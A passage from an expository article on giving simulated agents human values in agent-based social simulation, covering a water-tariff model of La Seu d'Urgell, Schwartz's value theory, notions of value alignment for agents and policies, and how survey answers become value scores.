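# Giving simulated people human values: methods, tests and policy use in agent-based social simulation

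## Simulated societies and theories of human values

Agent-based social simulation is a way of studying a society by building a small artificial one in a computer. An agent-based model contains many decision-makers, called agents, which represent people, households, firms or other bodies. Each agent follows its own rules and affects the other agents and their shared environment. The behaviour of the whole society results from the agents' many small decisions and is not programmed directly. Researchers use these models to explain how social patterns arise and to test policies before governments enact them. In one branch of the field, agents have values as well as an age and an income. Some care more about security and others about fairness or pleasure, so they make different choices.

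### A town, a tariff and 256 households

La Seu d'Urgell is a town of 12,000 people in the Catalan Pyrenees. Its residents pay for water by volume, and the price per cubic metre rises once a household passes certain thresholds. In *Agent-based modelling to simulate the socio-economic effects...*, Vidal Lamolla, Popartan and colleagues (2022) built a model of the town to see what might happen if the price depended on the time of day.

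The agents are 256 households, because the water company meters and bills households rather than individuals. Each has one to four residents, a type of housing, one of three income levels, and a list of water uses, each with a volume and a frequency. A shower takes 72 litres, for example, and a toilet flush takes 6. The environment consists of the tariff, the information each household gets about its consumption, and a network that links each household to four, six or eight others that it may imitate. The simulation covers one year in about 35,000 steps of 15 minutes.

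Under the new tariff, each household learns every week how much water it has used and what its bill would come to at that rate. It then decides whether to act based on its values, which are represented by one of four profiles. "Clients" and "techno-solutionists" want to save money, so they act if the projected bill has risen. "Committed" households and "environmentalists" want to save water, so they act if they use more than their share of average consumption. The profile also limits what a household can do. Techno-solutionists mostly buy more efficient devices, environmentalists only change their habits, and the other two can do both.

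The researchers first calibrated the model by running it under the existing tariff and adjusting the water uses until the totals resembled the utility's records. Simulated consumption came to 166.2 litres per person per day, compared with 167.8 in the real town. They then replaced the municipal volume blocks with three prices, for off-peak, mid-range and peak hours, and lowered all three by 26.5% to keep the company's income the same. They measured the new tariff's effect as the difference between the two runs.

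Water use fell by 17.2% overall. Low-income households cut their use by 25.0% and their bills fell by 9.3%, while high-income households cut their use by only 10.4%, yet their bills fell by 11.9%. A model with a single average household could not have shown this difference. The gap between profiles was wider still, with clients using 31.9% less water and environmentalists 0.9% less. But environmentalists in this model do not react to prices and can only change their habits, so their small response to a price policy is more a consequence of the model's rules than a discovery about environmentalists.

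The same method can be used to study other tariffs. Using a model calibrated on German data, Neugart and Sotoudehmollashahi found in *Water Pricing Schemes* (2026) that consumption is lower than under a uniform rate if each further block of water costs more, and higher if it costs less. Vidal Lamolla and colleagues want to understand how the parts of their model interact, and do not offer their figures as a forecast. *Modelling Domestic Water Use in Metropolitan Areas Using Socio-Cognitive Agents* (2021), which presents an earlier model of metropolitan Barcelona, takes the same view that nobody can really predict a whole society but a simulation can make its dynamics clearer under different conditions. Critics of the field object that modellers often pick their assumptions to fit the data and never properly validate the result.

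### Where the simulated people come from

The La Seu model needed only a few facts about each household, and even those were hard to get. Household sizes came from official Catalan statistics, but there were no income figures for the town, so the researchers used the income distribution of the Barcelona area.

Models with more detailed agents usually start from a synthetic population, an artificial set of people whose combined characteristics match the statistics of a real one. Chapuis, Taillandier and Drogoul (2022) explain in *Generation of Synthetic Populations in Social Simulations* that a synthetic population is never identical to the real one. It leaves out attributes that do not matter for the model and aims to reproduce aggregate measures such as the age pyramid or the proportion of men and women. Modellers build it from published tables, which might give the number of male labourers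 aged 16 to 24, and from samples of anonymous individual records, which typically cover 1% to 5% of the population and rarely as much as 10%.

This process usually produces people with an age, a sex, a job, an income and a household, but no known opinions. Aguilera, Albertí and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Enriched Population Synthesis*, attribute this largely to the available data. Privacy rules keep full census records closed, and surveys that ask about values are often small and don't cover all the demographic attributes a modeller wants. Roxburgh, Paolillo and colleagues (2025), in *Outlining some requirements for synthetic populations to initialise agent-based models*, add a historical reason. Most of the methods developed around microsimulation, which applies changes such as a new tax rule to individual records and for which psychological attributes are less useful. Roxburgh and colleagues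 see no obstacle in principle to adding these attributes like any others if a survey records them alongside demographic ones.

A modeller cannot safely assign values at random. According to Aguilera and colleagues, values vary with region and social group, and especially with economic development. If a model of La Seu spread environmentalists evenly across income groups when the real ones were mostly well off, it would overstate how much water rich households save under the tariff, and a council that relied on it would misjudge who bears the burden.

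### Schwartz's ten values

To give agents values, a modeller first needs a list of them. The usual list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values in *Basic Human Values* as "desirable, trans-situational goals, varying in importance" that guide people's lives. "Trans-situational" means that a value applies across situations, so someone who cares about security cares about it at work, at home and in the voting booth. "Varying in importance" means that people differ mainly in how they rank the values, since nearly everyone recognises all of them. Schwartz derives ten values from three requirements of human life: bodily needs, coordination with others, and the survival of groups.

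| Value | What the person wants | Side of the circle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
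| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break expectations | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

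The rows follow the order of the values around a circle, which closes with universalism next to self-direction. Conformity and tradition share one segment. Neighbouring values have similar motives, so one act can often serve both. For example, pursuing success serves achievement but also suits power, because it tends to bring authority over others. Values on opposite sides conflict. Seeking novelty undermines old customs, and seeking success for oneself can obstruct helping people who need one's help. These conflicts form two broad oppositions, openness to change against conservation and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. The profiles in La Seu are a very coarse version of the second, with money-savers on one side and water-savers on the other.

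The circle is more useful to a modeller than the list because it predicts a pattern across the whole set of values. If a behaviour is most strongly associated with universalism and least with security, its association with the other eight values should decline step by step in both directions around the circle from universalism to security. Schwartz reports support for the structure in samples from 67 nations. When researchers in 18 countries added survey items for values they thought were missing, the new items fitted into the existing ten. The circle also seems to hold when people's priorities change. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, describes studies in which a rise in one value came with a rise in its neighbours and a fall in the values opposite. A 2012 revision by Schwartz and colleagues divides the same circle into 19 values.

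A person can care about two values that sit opposite each other on the circle. Schwartz (2022) points out that people do pursue competing values, but through different acts, at different times and in different settings. An agent that works ruthlessly all week and volunteers on Sunday is consistent with the theory, though it is easy to write a program that wrongly rules such an agent out.

### Inglehart's two kinds of priorities

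The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, a central figure in the World Values Survey, distinguished materialist priorities, such as economic and physical security, from post-materialist ones, such as self-expression and quality of life. In much of the world, older people are more materialist in this sense than younger people. Inglehart argued that people form their values in adolescence and change them little afterwards, so those who grew up poor or in danger still care about security when times improve. Societies that stay prosperous therefore become more post-materialist as younger generations replace older ones.

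Schwartz discusses two other reasons why the old might differ from the young. Failing strength makes safety and routine worth more, and a family and a career give people something to preserve. All three explanations predict that older people care more about security, so a single survey cannot distinguish between them. But the modeller of a thirty-year simulation has to choose between them. If Inglehart is right, an agent aged 35 should keep most of its values until 65. If ageing and stage of life explain the difference, every agent should come to value security more as it gets older. The evidence on how fast values change is mixed. Steinert cites research in Central and Eastern Europe that found no significant effect on people's values even five or six years after the communist regimes fell, and other research in which people who moved from Poland to Britain changed theirs noticeably. Fixed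 values look like a reasonable simplification for a one-year water model.

### What a value is not

Several things besides values move people to act, and if a model mixes them up, its explanation of its agents' actions will be wrong. For example, one household in La Seu has a garden.

People have **needs**, such as drinking, cooking and using the toilet. The encyclopedia entry *Social Values and Norms* defines a need as something a person requires to go on functioning, and a value as a belief about what is desirable. The La Seu model treats these uses of water as essential, so no price will change them. Needs and values are not fully separate, since Schwartz derives some values from bodily needs, and a rival theory by Valdiney Gouveia and colleagues treats all values as expressions of needs.

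The household also cares about nature. This is a **value**, part of universalism, and it influences choices about flying and voting as much as choices about the lawn.

If an agent believes that its neighbours expect nobody to water a lawn in August, that is a **norm** for the agent. Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, hold that a norm exists for a person who perceives that others do something or expect it. They write each norm in four parts: who it applies to, the action, the conditions, and whether the action is obliged, permitted or forbidden. Their definition is wider than the one in the encyclopedia entry, where something people merely happen to do, such as drinking coffee, is a custom and not a norm. Modellers tend to need the wider definition because agents often copy what they see.

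The household's view that the new tariff is unfair is an **opinion**, a judgement about one object, which psychologists would call an "attitude". Values help to predict opinions. In the European Social Survey of 2002–03, more than 35,000 people said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Schwartz found that people who gave more importance to hedonism and universalism tended to agree, while those who gave more importance to conformity and tradition tended to disagree.

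The household's members also place themselves on the left. This is an **ideology**, a general position on political questions. Ideologies draw on values but also include beliefs about how society works, so two people with the same values can belong to different parties. Aguilera and colleagues therefore record values, ideologies and opinions as separate attributes of each simulated person.

Distinguishing values from norms matters most once the model is running. Mercuur and colleagues treat an agent's values as fixed and its norms as changeable. If half the households on a street let their lawns go brown, the norm has changed within a summer, even though nobody's values need have changed.

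### Why modellers turned to values

The standard agent of economics, or homo economicus, maximizes its own payoff. It is simple to program, but in some settings it predicts human behavior poorly. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A purely self-interested player should accept any positive offer, but Mercuur and colleagues note that real people turn down offers as high as 40% of the sum.

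Self-interest could still explain these rejections. Some economists argue that people have learned from repeated dealings that refusing a low offer now brings better offers later. But that account treats fairness only as a means of getting money, while many people who reject a low offer would call it unfair. This points to the second motive for using values, which is to explain behaviour. People already use values and norms to explain one another's conduct, and the same few words apply in many situations. A councillor who asks why a price rise had no effect on a certain street can understand the answer that its residents care about the river and hardly look at the bill.

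Vidal Lamolla and colleagues similarly criticised earlier studies of dynamic water pricing for assuming that the whole population responds uniformly to a tariff. Using a later model with the same number of profiles, Vidal Lamolla, Molinos Senante and colleagues found in *Assessing urban water demand-side management policies before their implementation* that nudges cut water use more than prices did. This comparison requires agents who consider more than money.

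Agents with human values are not necessarily kind, since power and achievement are values too. An agent that values only wealth is roughly homo economicus. Values also don't fully determine what a person will do. Mercuur and colleagues cite a study in which values predicted 15 different actions in every country it covered, and a review of environmental psychology that found a consistent but weak link between values and actions. Habits, money, norms and the available options must also affect how people act on their values, so the psychology doesn't support a model in which values alone determine actions.

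### Eight papers, several meanings of "value"

In January 2024 the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* published a special section on modelling values. In *Modelling Values in Social, Technical, and Ecological Systems*, the editors, Melnyk, Edmonds and colleagues (2024), hoped values would help the field get past the "old school" rational agent. They admitted that building values explicitly into agent-based models was not yet common practice. The section's eight papers cover pandemic management, economic output, government responses to COVID-19, the moral effects of new technology, opinion dynamics, diet, local community projects and fisheries.

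Seven of the eight papers draw on psychology, and four name Schwartz's theory. Melnyk and colleagues say psychological theories are popular because they have a large body of evidence, but warn that psychology looks mainly at individuals and tends to miss interactions between them. The other paper, by de Wildt and van de Poel, follows the philosopher John Dewey in holding that a society's values may change in response to a moral problem created by a technology.

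The papers use data less consistently. Three take data from the European Social Survey, a fourth relies on interviews, and the other four use no empirical data on values. This matters less because the editors classify every paper's purpose as illustration, analogy or theoretical exploration. A model that explores what would follow if Dewey were right does not need survey data, though it would need some before anyone used it to set a water tariff.

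The papers also use different definitions of a value. In the diet model, values are the weights people give to price, taste, ethics and health. The fisheries model has financial, cultural, reputational and legal values. In the opinion dynamics paper, Weinans and colleagues count any stable predisposition as a value, including a person's occupation, religion and party membership. Aguilera and colleagues would put these in at least two different categories.

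## What "value-aligned" means for a simulated agent and for a simulated policy

The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem, now standard in artificial intelligence, of how to build autonomous systems whose behaviour is provably aligned with human values. Perello-Moragues and Noriega (2019), in *A Playground for the Value Alignment Problem*, thought a solution for every autonomous system unlikely, so they chose public policy as a smaller version of the problem to study first. Noriega and Plaza (2022), continuing this work in *The Use of Agent-based Simulation of Public Policy Design*, take "provably" to require measurement rather than mathematical proof. In their view, a researcher has to name a set of values and then find an objective way to measure how consistent a system's behaviour is with them.

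In a policy simulation, both the simulated households and the policy have values. The households' values affect whether they shorten their showers or buy a new washing machine. The policy's values are reflected in a council's decisions to count lower water use as an improvement, to treat a tariff as a fair way to achieve it, and to judge the result by particular figures. Perello-Moragues and Noriega treat the two sets of values as separate problems, and they need not match. As the money-saving "clients" of La Seu showed, a tariff can get households to use water more sustainably even if they don't care about sustainability.

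### Three claims in one word

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that researchers often use the term "value alignment" imprecisely and sometimes don't define it. It proposes defining value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates the normative question of which values AI agents ought to follow from the technical question of how to make them do so. Both accounts suit AI systems that work for people. A simulated household instead stands in for a real one, so "aligned" can also mean that it behaves like the real household.

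Calling a simulated household "value-aligned" can mean that it decides as the real household would. This is **descriptive alignment**, and only data about real people can support it. The term can also mean that the household acts consistently with the value profile the modeller gave it, which anyone can check by tracing its decisions through the program. Or it can mean that the simulated town ends up in a state that satisfies values somebody has chosen as goals. This is **normative alignment**, and checking it requires first deciding whose values count and how to measure them.

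An agent can follow its profile perfectly and still be a poor model of a real person. The simulated environmentalists of La Seu never react to prices, though real ones presumably respond to their water bills. Perfect consistency should make a modeller suspicious, because real people who value nature don't always act on it.

Descriptive and normative alignment differ most when the real population is prejudiced. Suppose a council plans a rent subsidy for poor families and wants to know how many of them will find a flat. If four in ten landlords turn away anyone on benefits, four in ten simulated landlords should do the same. If the simulated landlords were all fair-minded, far more families would find homes in the model, and the council wouldn't learn how discrimination would limit its subsidy. A modeller who includes prejudiced agents doesn't endorse their prejudice. When Aguilera and colleagues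 add values to a synthetic population, they likewise want it to preserve the make-up of a region's real population, whatever one thinks of that population's values.

A simulation can place prejudice in its agents or in its policies, and this choice affects what it can show. Aguilera, Montes and colleagues (2024), in *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?*, built a model of Barcelona to study aporophobia, the rejection of poor people. Its citizens choose what to do according to needs such as food, shelter and company. The discrimination is in the laws, which the researchers labelled as discriminatory or not with the help of specialised charities. For example, a fine for sleeping on the street counts as discriminatory, but a minimum income does not. The model can show how such laws affect the distribution of wealth, but not the effects of hostile employers or neighbours, because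 its citizens act on needs rather than hostility. The researchers note that blaming the poor makes anti-poverty policies unpopular and harder to pass. A model meant to forecast whether a policy would pass would therefore have to include that hostility in its agents.

### Well-behaved models as stand-ins for people

Some modellers now use language models as agents, and there is direct evidence that good conduct and good prediction can conflict in these agents. A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers usually train it further to give answers that people approve of, which produces an "aligned" model.

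*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares how well 120 pairs of models, each a base model and an aligned one from the same provider, predict human decisions. The test set was 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games, such as dividing a sum of money, haggling over a price, deciding whether to believe a seller, or choosing whether to cooperate with a partner. The researchers gave each model the history of a game up to a human decision, recorded the probability it assigned to each possible choice, and measured how well these probabilities correlated with what people did. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Explicitly asking the models to predict what a human would do did not help the aligned ones. In the bargaining and negotiation games, base models given that prompt predicted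 better in 105 comparisons and aligned models in 3.

The result reversed in simpler settings, where aligned models won by about four to one on single-round games and by about two to one on choices between lotteries. They also did better on the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history. Shapira and colleagues infer that the extra training shifts a model's predictions towards how people ought to behave. Such predictions are accurate enough at first but become less so once people start to repay favours and retaliate.

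I would put more trust in the finding than in this explanation.

"Ought" covers two different standards here, acting fairly and playing the best strategy. Shapira and colleagues describe aligned models as leaning towards fair and cooperative conduct, but in the single-round games the aligned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which each player makes the best reply to the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means betraying the other player. The people in the longer games were playing against language models, mostly without knowing it, and might treat other people differently.

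Simulated societies risk being too harmonious. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) warns that models trained to be agreeable would understate the risks in real social settings and could seriously mislead policy, though its evidence on the cause is only correlational. According to *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), safety-tuned agents often suppress partisan and hostile behaviour and settle into polite agreement, which researchers may mistake for plausible human behaviour. A council that tested a contested tariff on such agents would probably hear fewer complaints than real people would make.

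### Alignment functions, groundings and value systems

Judging whether an agent or a policy serves sustainability requires a rule for measuring sustainability. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of such a rule step by step.

The definitions start with a set *E* of things to evaluate, such as routes for a driver or policy outcomes for a government. An **alignment function** scores each item *e* in the set on one value, with a higher score meaning that the item serves the value better. With *m* values there are *m* such functions, A₁ to Aₘ. Together they form the **grounding**, G(e) = (A₁(e), …, Aₘ(e)), which fixes what the values mean in this model. An agent's **value system** is its overall ranking of the items, with ties allowed. The agent gets this ranking from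 an aggregation function *f*, which combines the scores into one number, f(A₁(e), …, Aₘ(e)).

In one example, a driver chooses between a short route through a congested city centre and a slightly slower highway. Efficiency is minus the travel time, and sustainability is minus the fuel consumption, because less of each is better. The driver considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability.

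| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | 2 × efficiency + sustainability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the highway because it saves enough fuel to make up for the lost time, even though saving time matters more to them than saving fuel.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues caution that such results depend on the units. If the travel times in their example are in hours, converting them to minutes gives −108 and −126, the totals become −218 and −253.2, and the same driver with the same weights now goes through the city. Calling one value "twice as important" as another therefore means nothing until the modeller has fixed the scales. The modeller can put every value on a scale from 0 to 1, but then has to decide what counts as 0 and as 1.

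A value profile is therefore only the part of a value system that supplies the weights. Two agents with identical weights can still rank the same policies in opposite orders if they ground the values differently. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that all agents in a domain share roughly one grounding and differ in how they weigh the values. This assumption makes it easier to learn value systems from observed choices, but they acknowledge that it doesn't always hold. Fairness, for instance, can mean a balance of give and take or an equal division of work.

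They hypothesize that the formula can reproduce the results of human deliberation closely enough, without claiming that people reason this way, and they leave the test to later work. Until then, a modeller can use the definitions to show that an agent acts consistently with its profile, but not that it is descriptively aligned.

### Scoring a law

The same apparatus can score a law. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, begin with a preference P(s, s′), a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how much a given person prefers state s′ to state s with respect to one value. They then imagine the world with the law in force and follow many possible sequences of events. The law's alignment with the value is the average preference over all the steps:

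alignment = (sum of P(state before, state after) over all steps of all paths) ÷ (total number of steps)

A positive result means that, under the law, society tends to move towards states the person prefers. There are usually too many paths to follow them all, so Sierra and colleagues take a random sample.

They tried this on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The two players get 6 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 9 and the other player nothing. The laws are three tax regimes: no tax, a flat tax of one third, and an incremental tax that leaves a gain of 3 untaxed but takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9. The value is equality, for which they wrote four preference functions.

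Under the strictest version, a state is better if the gap between the players' totals is smaller relative to the richer player's total. When one player always cooperates and the other acts at random, the incremental tax does best by this measure and the other two regimes tie. For example, if both players cooperate in one round and the second player defects in the next, their totals without tax are 6 and 15, a relative gap of 0.60. The flat tax leaves them with 4 and 10, the same relative gap. The incremental tax leaves them with 3 and 7, a relative gap of 0.57.

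Another version ranks states higher when the player has more, regardless of equality. In the same situation, it ranks having no tax first and the incremental tax last. This hardly counts as a version of equality, but a modeller could still give it that label without any mathematical error. A reader therefore learns very little from the claim that a tax "aligns with equality" without knowing the grounding.

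The averaging also hides changes between the start and end of a path. The strict version scores each step as the gap before minus the gap after, so the intermediate terms cancel out and only the first and last gaps matter. Two societies with the same initial and final inequality get the same score, even if one went through long periods of extreme inequality in between. Sierra and colleagues suggest refinements, such as accounting for fluctuations or giving some states more weight.

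A more direct method is to state how far each law promotes or demotes each value. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* discusses these "norm promotion functions", which researchers often use without spelling out the mathematics. They save a lot of computing, but the modeller then has to assume, for example, that a tax promotes equality, whereas in a simulation that claim can turn out to be false.

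### Effectiveness, adequacy and acceptability

A real policy involves several values and many people who disagree about them. Noriega and Plaza first ask which values are relevant and whose values the policy should represent. They then turn each value into measurable goals and look for instruments that might achieve them. For example, sustainability might become a 15% cut in domestic water use over five years, with a subsidy for efficient devices and a publicity campaign as the instruments. There is consensus on some goals, so the policy should pursue them regardless of what any one group wants, while other goals belong to particular groups.

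They propose to assess a simulated policy in three ways:

- **Effectiveness** is how far the policy achieves the consensual goals.
- **Adequacy** is whether the means are reasonable, given their side effects.
- **Acceptability** is how well the policy fits the values of the people involved, including both the simulated households and the organisations that negotiate the policy.

If La Seu had set a target of 15%, the simulated tariff would have been effective, since it achieved a 17.2% cut. Its adequacy is more doubtful because of how it divided the savings between rich and poor. Its acceptability would depend on the household. One that wanted a lower bill might be content, while one that cared about fairness might object to who got the larger discount.

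Perello-Moragues and Noriega similarly distinguish effective policies, whose results match their declared objectives, from good policies, whose results are good according to the values of the people concerned. Because this definition of "good" depends on what those people value, a high acceptability score does not show that a policy is morally right. A prejudiced town, for example, might find a discriminatory law highly acceptable.

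Assessing a policy by its acceptability also requires descriptive alignment. A council can use simulated residents to predict whether real residents would accept a policy only if the simulated residents have the real residents' values. If the modeller has made them all generous, they will approve of generous policies that real residents may reject.

### A good total with a failed value

Noriega and Plaza assess whether a policy satisfies a whole set of values by giving each value a weight and a required level, which they call an aspiration level, and then combining the results. The figures below are invented, with satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1.

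| Value | Weight | Required level | Tariff A | Tariff B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sustainability | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Fairness | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Efficiency | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Weighted total | | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

Tariff A scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.71. The same weights applied to the required levels give 0.57, so the tariff passes overall even though it fails on fairness. Noriega and Plaza accept such results. In their illustration, a state of the world is "effectively aligned" because success on most values compensates for failure on two less important ones.

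Even if tariff A scored zero on fairness, its other scores would give it a total of 0.59, and it would still pass. Tariff B meets all three requirements but comes second. A council that reads only the bottom row will choose tariff A, which fails on fairness, and may never learn that tariff B met every requirement.

### Can one value make up for another?

This method assumes consequentialism, which here means judging whether something serves a value by its results, and commensurability, which means that values can be traded against each other on a common scale. Perello-Moragues and Noriega treat both as working assumptions, not essential ones. They find them natural for simulation, where the state of the world is a list of measurable indicators. They acknowledge that many people consider values incommensurable, but argue that people do act, and have to resolve conflicts between their values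 to do so, so values must be commensurable at least in their minds.

Consequentialism can account for more values than one might expect. For example, if residents care whether the council consulted them, the modeller can add consultation to the list of indicators. Duties are harder to represent this way. A council might believe that it must never cut off a family's water, but a model that counts disconnections would score cutting off one family as better if it frightened two others into paying, because that lowers the count.

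*Weak comparability of values as a foundation for ecological economics* (Martinez-Alier, Munda and O'Neill, 1998) makes the best-developed objection to commensurability in environmental policy. It uses an example from the philosopher Otto Neurath, in which two factories make the same quantity of the same product, one with 200 workers and 100 tons of coal, the other with 300 workers and 40 tons. Market prices will show which method is cheaper, but which one a society should choose depends on how much coal future generations will need and whether solar or water power will improve. Neurath saw no way to reduce these considerations to one unit.

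The choice need not be arbitrary. Martinez-Alier and colleagues distinguish incommensurable options, which have no common measure, from incomparable ones, and hold that people can compare options rationally without a single scale. They object to additive scores because these are completely compensatory, so a large enough gain on one value can offset a loss on any other. For example, the Uwa people of Colombia declared their land sacred to keep oil companies out. Giving sacredness a weight of 0.3 in an additive score would misrepresent their position, because a large enough gain on another value could then offset the loss of sacred land.

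People may be able to choose without a common scale, although Perello-Moragues and Noriega suppose that making choices shows they have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes an example by the philosopher Joseph Raz in which someone can become a lawyer or a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. The person can still choose. On one theory, a choice is justified as long as no other option is better, and on another, the chosen option only has to be good enough. Neither theory needs a common scale.

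Some philosophers think Raz's example shows only that "better" is a vague word, or that we know too little about the careers. Ruth Chang argues that the careers may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Programming such an agent also raises a practical problem, because the agent could swap the musical career for a slightly worse legal one, then for a slightly worse musical one, and so on. Each swap would be permissible, but the agent would end up worse off. One reply is that choosing a career commits a person to it, but a modeller would have to write that commitment into the program.

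For the simulated households, a weighted sum is a hypothesis about how people decide, and data can count against it, but for the policy it is a decision about which losses are tolerable, which no survey of behaviour can settle. A modeller who is unsure can add what Martinez-Alier and colleagues call a veto threshold, a level below which an option is rejected whatever its gains elsewhere. A veto on fairness at 0.5 would rule out tariff A, but one at 0.3 would not. Someone still has to choose the threshold, but residents can see it and argue about it.

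### Policy models as a test bed for AI

Perello-Moragues and Noriega hope that policy simulation can serve as a shared test problem for value alignment, as chess did for early AI and RoboCup, a robot football competition, did for robotics. They propose a shared model of an ideal city with published indicators, explicit aggregation rules and standard scenarios, so that researchers could compare different agents and policies under the same conditions. Noriega and Plaza add that the methods should also work for online systems in which artificial agents interact with people.

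The comparison with chess makes the proposal look somewhat better than it is. Everyone agrees on what checkmate is, but the winner in a simulated city depends on the grounding and the weights. If the organisers fix these in advance, competitors can show only that they are good at reaching a given score, and the competition does not address which score to aim for. The household agents also differ from the AI systems that worry people, because a modeller writes the agents' values into the program and can look them up, whereas developers have to infer what a trained language model has learned.

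That difference is also an advantage, because researchers can check an estimate of a simulated person's values against the true ones, which are unknown for a real person. *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (2020) uses simulated people who care about wealth, fairness and norms, in a model calibrated to human behaviour. An artificial agent estimates how much each of these matters to a particular simulated person. This is difficult because different combinations of values and norms can lead to the same behaviour, and one of the methods tested uses counterfactuals to reduce the ambiguity.

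*Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) uses a language model to simulate what might happen in society if people followed a piece of AI advice, then uses the prediction to produce safer advice. The predicting model doesn't need good values because it only predicts consequences. The method improved results by over 20% on a new dataset and won 70% of comparisons with the strongest alternative on existing safety benchmarks. These tests evaluate the advice but not the predictions, so the advice could have improved even if the predictions were wrong.

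## Turning survey answers into value and ideology scores

Modellers who want a simulated town to share the values of a real one usually have to get those values from surveys. Respondents say how much they resemble a described person, or which goals they want their country to pursue, and researchers turn the answers into scores. The arithmetic is simple, but most steps can be done in more than one way, and the choice affects which simulated residents count as holding a given value.

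### Who answers the questions

The World Values Survey and the European Values Study cover the most countries. They share a core of questions and measure values with Inglehart's materialist/post-materialist index. Their latest joint file combines 102 surveys from 2017 to 2022, with more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries and regions, according to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*. The World Values Survey began its eighth wave in January 2024 and planned to finish it in 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey* page. Fieldwork for the European Values Study's sixth wave started in the first country in December 2025. The study's *Survey 2026* outline keeps seven traditional topics, such as work, family and religion, and adds six from European Union policy documents, including the rule of law and the welfare state.

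The European Social Survey has asked random samples of people aged 15 and over Schwartz's questions about every two years since 2002. In November 2025, its organisers released the complete data for Round 11, which covers 31 countries in 2023–24, according to the University of Latvia's *European Social Survey Round 11 Data Now Available* (2025). Round 12 followed in 2025–26.

Regional surveys match the people in a model more closely. For their synthetic population, Aguilera and colleagues used Barcelona's 2021 values survey, with about 1,300 respondents, and Catalonia's 2023 survey, with about 3,100, both of which combine Schwartz's approach with Inglehart's. But Catalonia has about eight million inhabitants, so an evenly spread sample of 3,100 would include only about five people from La Seu. A modeller of the town would have to estimate its residents' values from similar people elsewhere,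 which is one reason to merge surveys with census data.

### From 21 portraits to ten scores

Up to Round 11, the European Social Survey measured values with 21 short portraits. One described a person who strongly believes that people should care for nature, and another described a person who wants a lot of money and expensive things. Respondents rated how much each person was like them, from 1 ("very much like me") to 6 ("not like me at all"). In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003), Schwartz explains that portraits suit people with little schooling, who had found an earlier list of abstract values difficult. The developers simplified the wording until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item.

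GESIS, a German social science institute that documents the scale, recommends reversing the answers first, so that a higher number means greater importance. On a six-point scale, the reversed answer is 7 minus the original. Each value's raw score is then the average of its items, three for universalism and two for each of the others. The last step, centring, subtracts the respondent's own average:

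centred score = average of the value's items − average of all 21 items

Here is the calculation for an invented resident of La Seu.

| Value | Answers | Reversed | Raw score | Centred score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-direction | 3, 2 | 4, 5 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| Stimulation | 4, 5 | 3, 2 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Hedonism | 3, 4 | 4, 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Achievement | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Power | 5, 4 | 2, 3 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
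| Security | 2, 2 | 5, 5 | 5.0 | +1.0 |
| Conformity | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Tradition | 2, 4 | 5, 3 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Benevolence | 2, 1 | 5, 6 | 5.5 | +1.5 |
| Universalism | 2, 3, 1 | 5, 4, 6 | 5.0 | +1.0 |

Her reversed answers add up to 84, so her average is 84 ÷ 21 = 4.0. (The average of her ten raw scores is slightly different, 3.95, because universalism has an extra item.)

Her score of +1.0 on universalism is less than one standard deviation above the average, so it does not make her unusually concerned about the environment. Across the 29 countries in the 2012 survey, the average was +0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.63. If the scores follow a bell curve, about four in five people rate universalism above their own average. A modeller who made every agent with a positive score a water-saver would therefore have most of the town saving water.

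Scoring one respondent by hand is worthwhile because published tools contain mistakes. The function *ess_values*, written for the statistics language R, turns an answer of 5 into a 3 instead of a 2, so "not like me" counts the same as "a little like me". GESIS's table of reference scores has the wrong labels on six of its ten rows. It lists the average for security as 3.54, which is actually the average of the two power items. The security items average about 4.8, so a modeller who copied the table would make simulated Europeans care much less about security than the survey respondents do.

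### Whether to subtract the average

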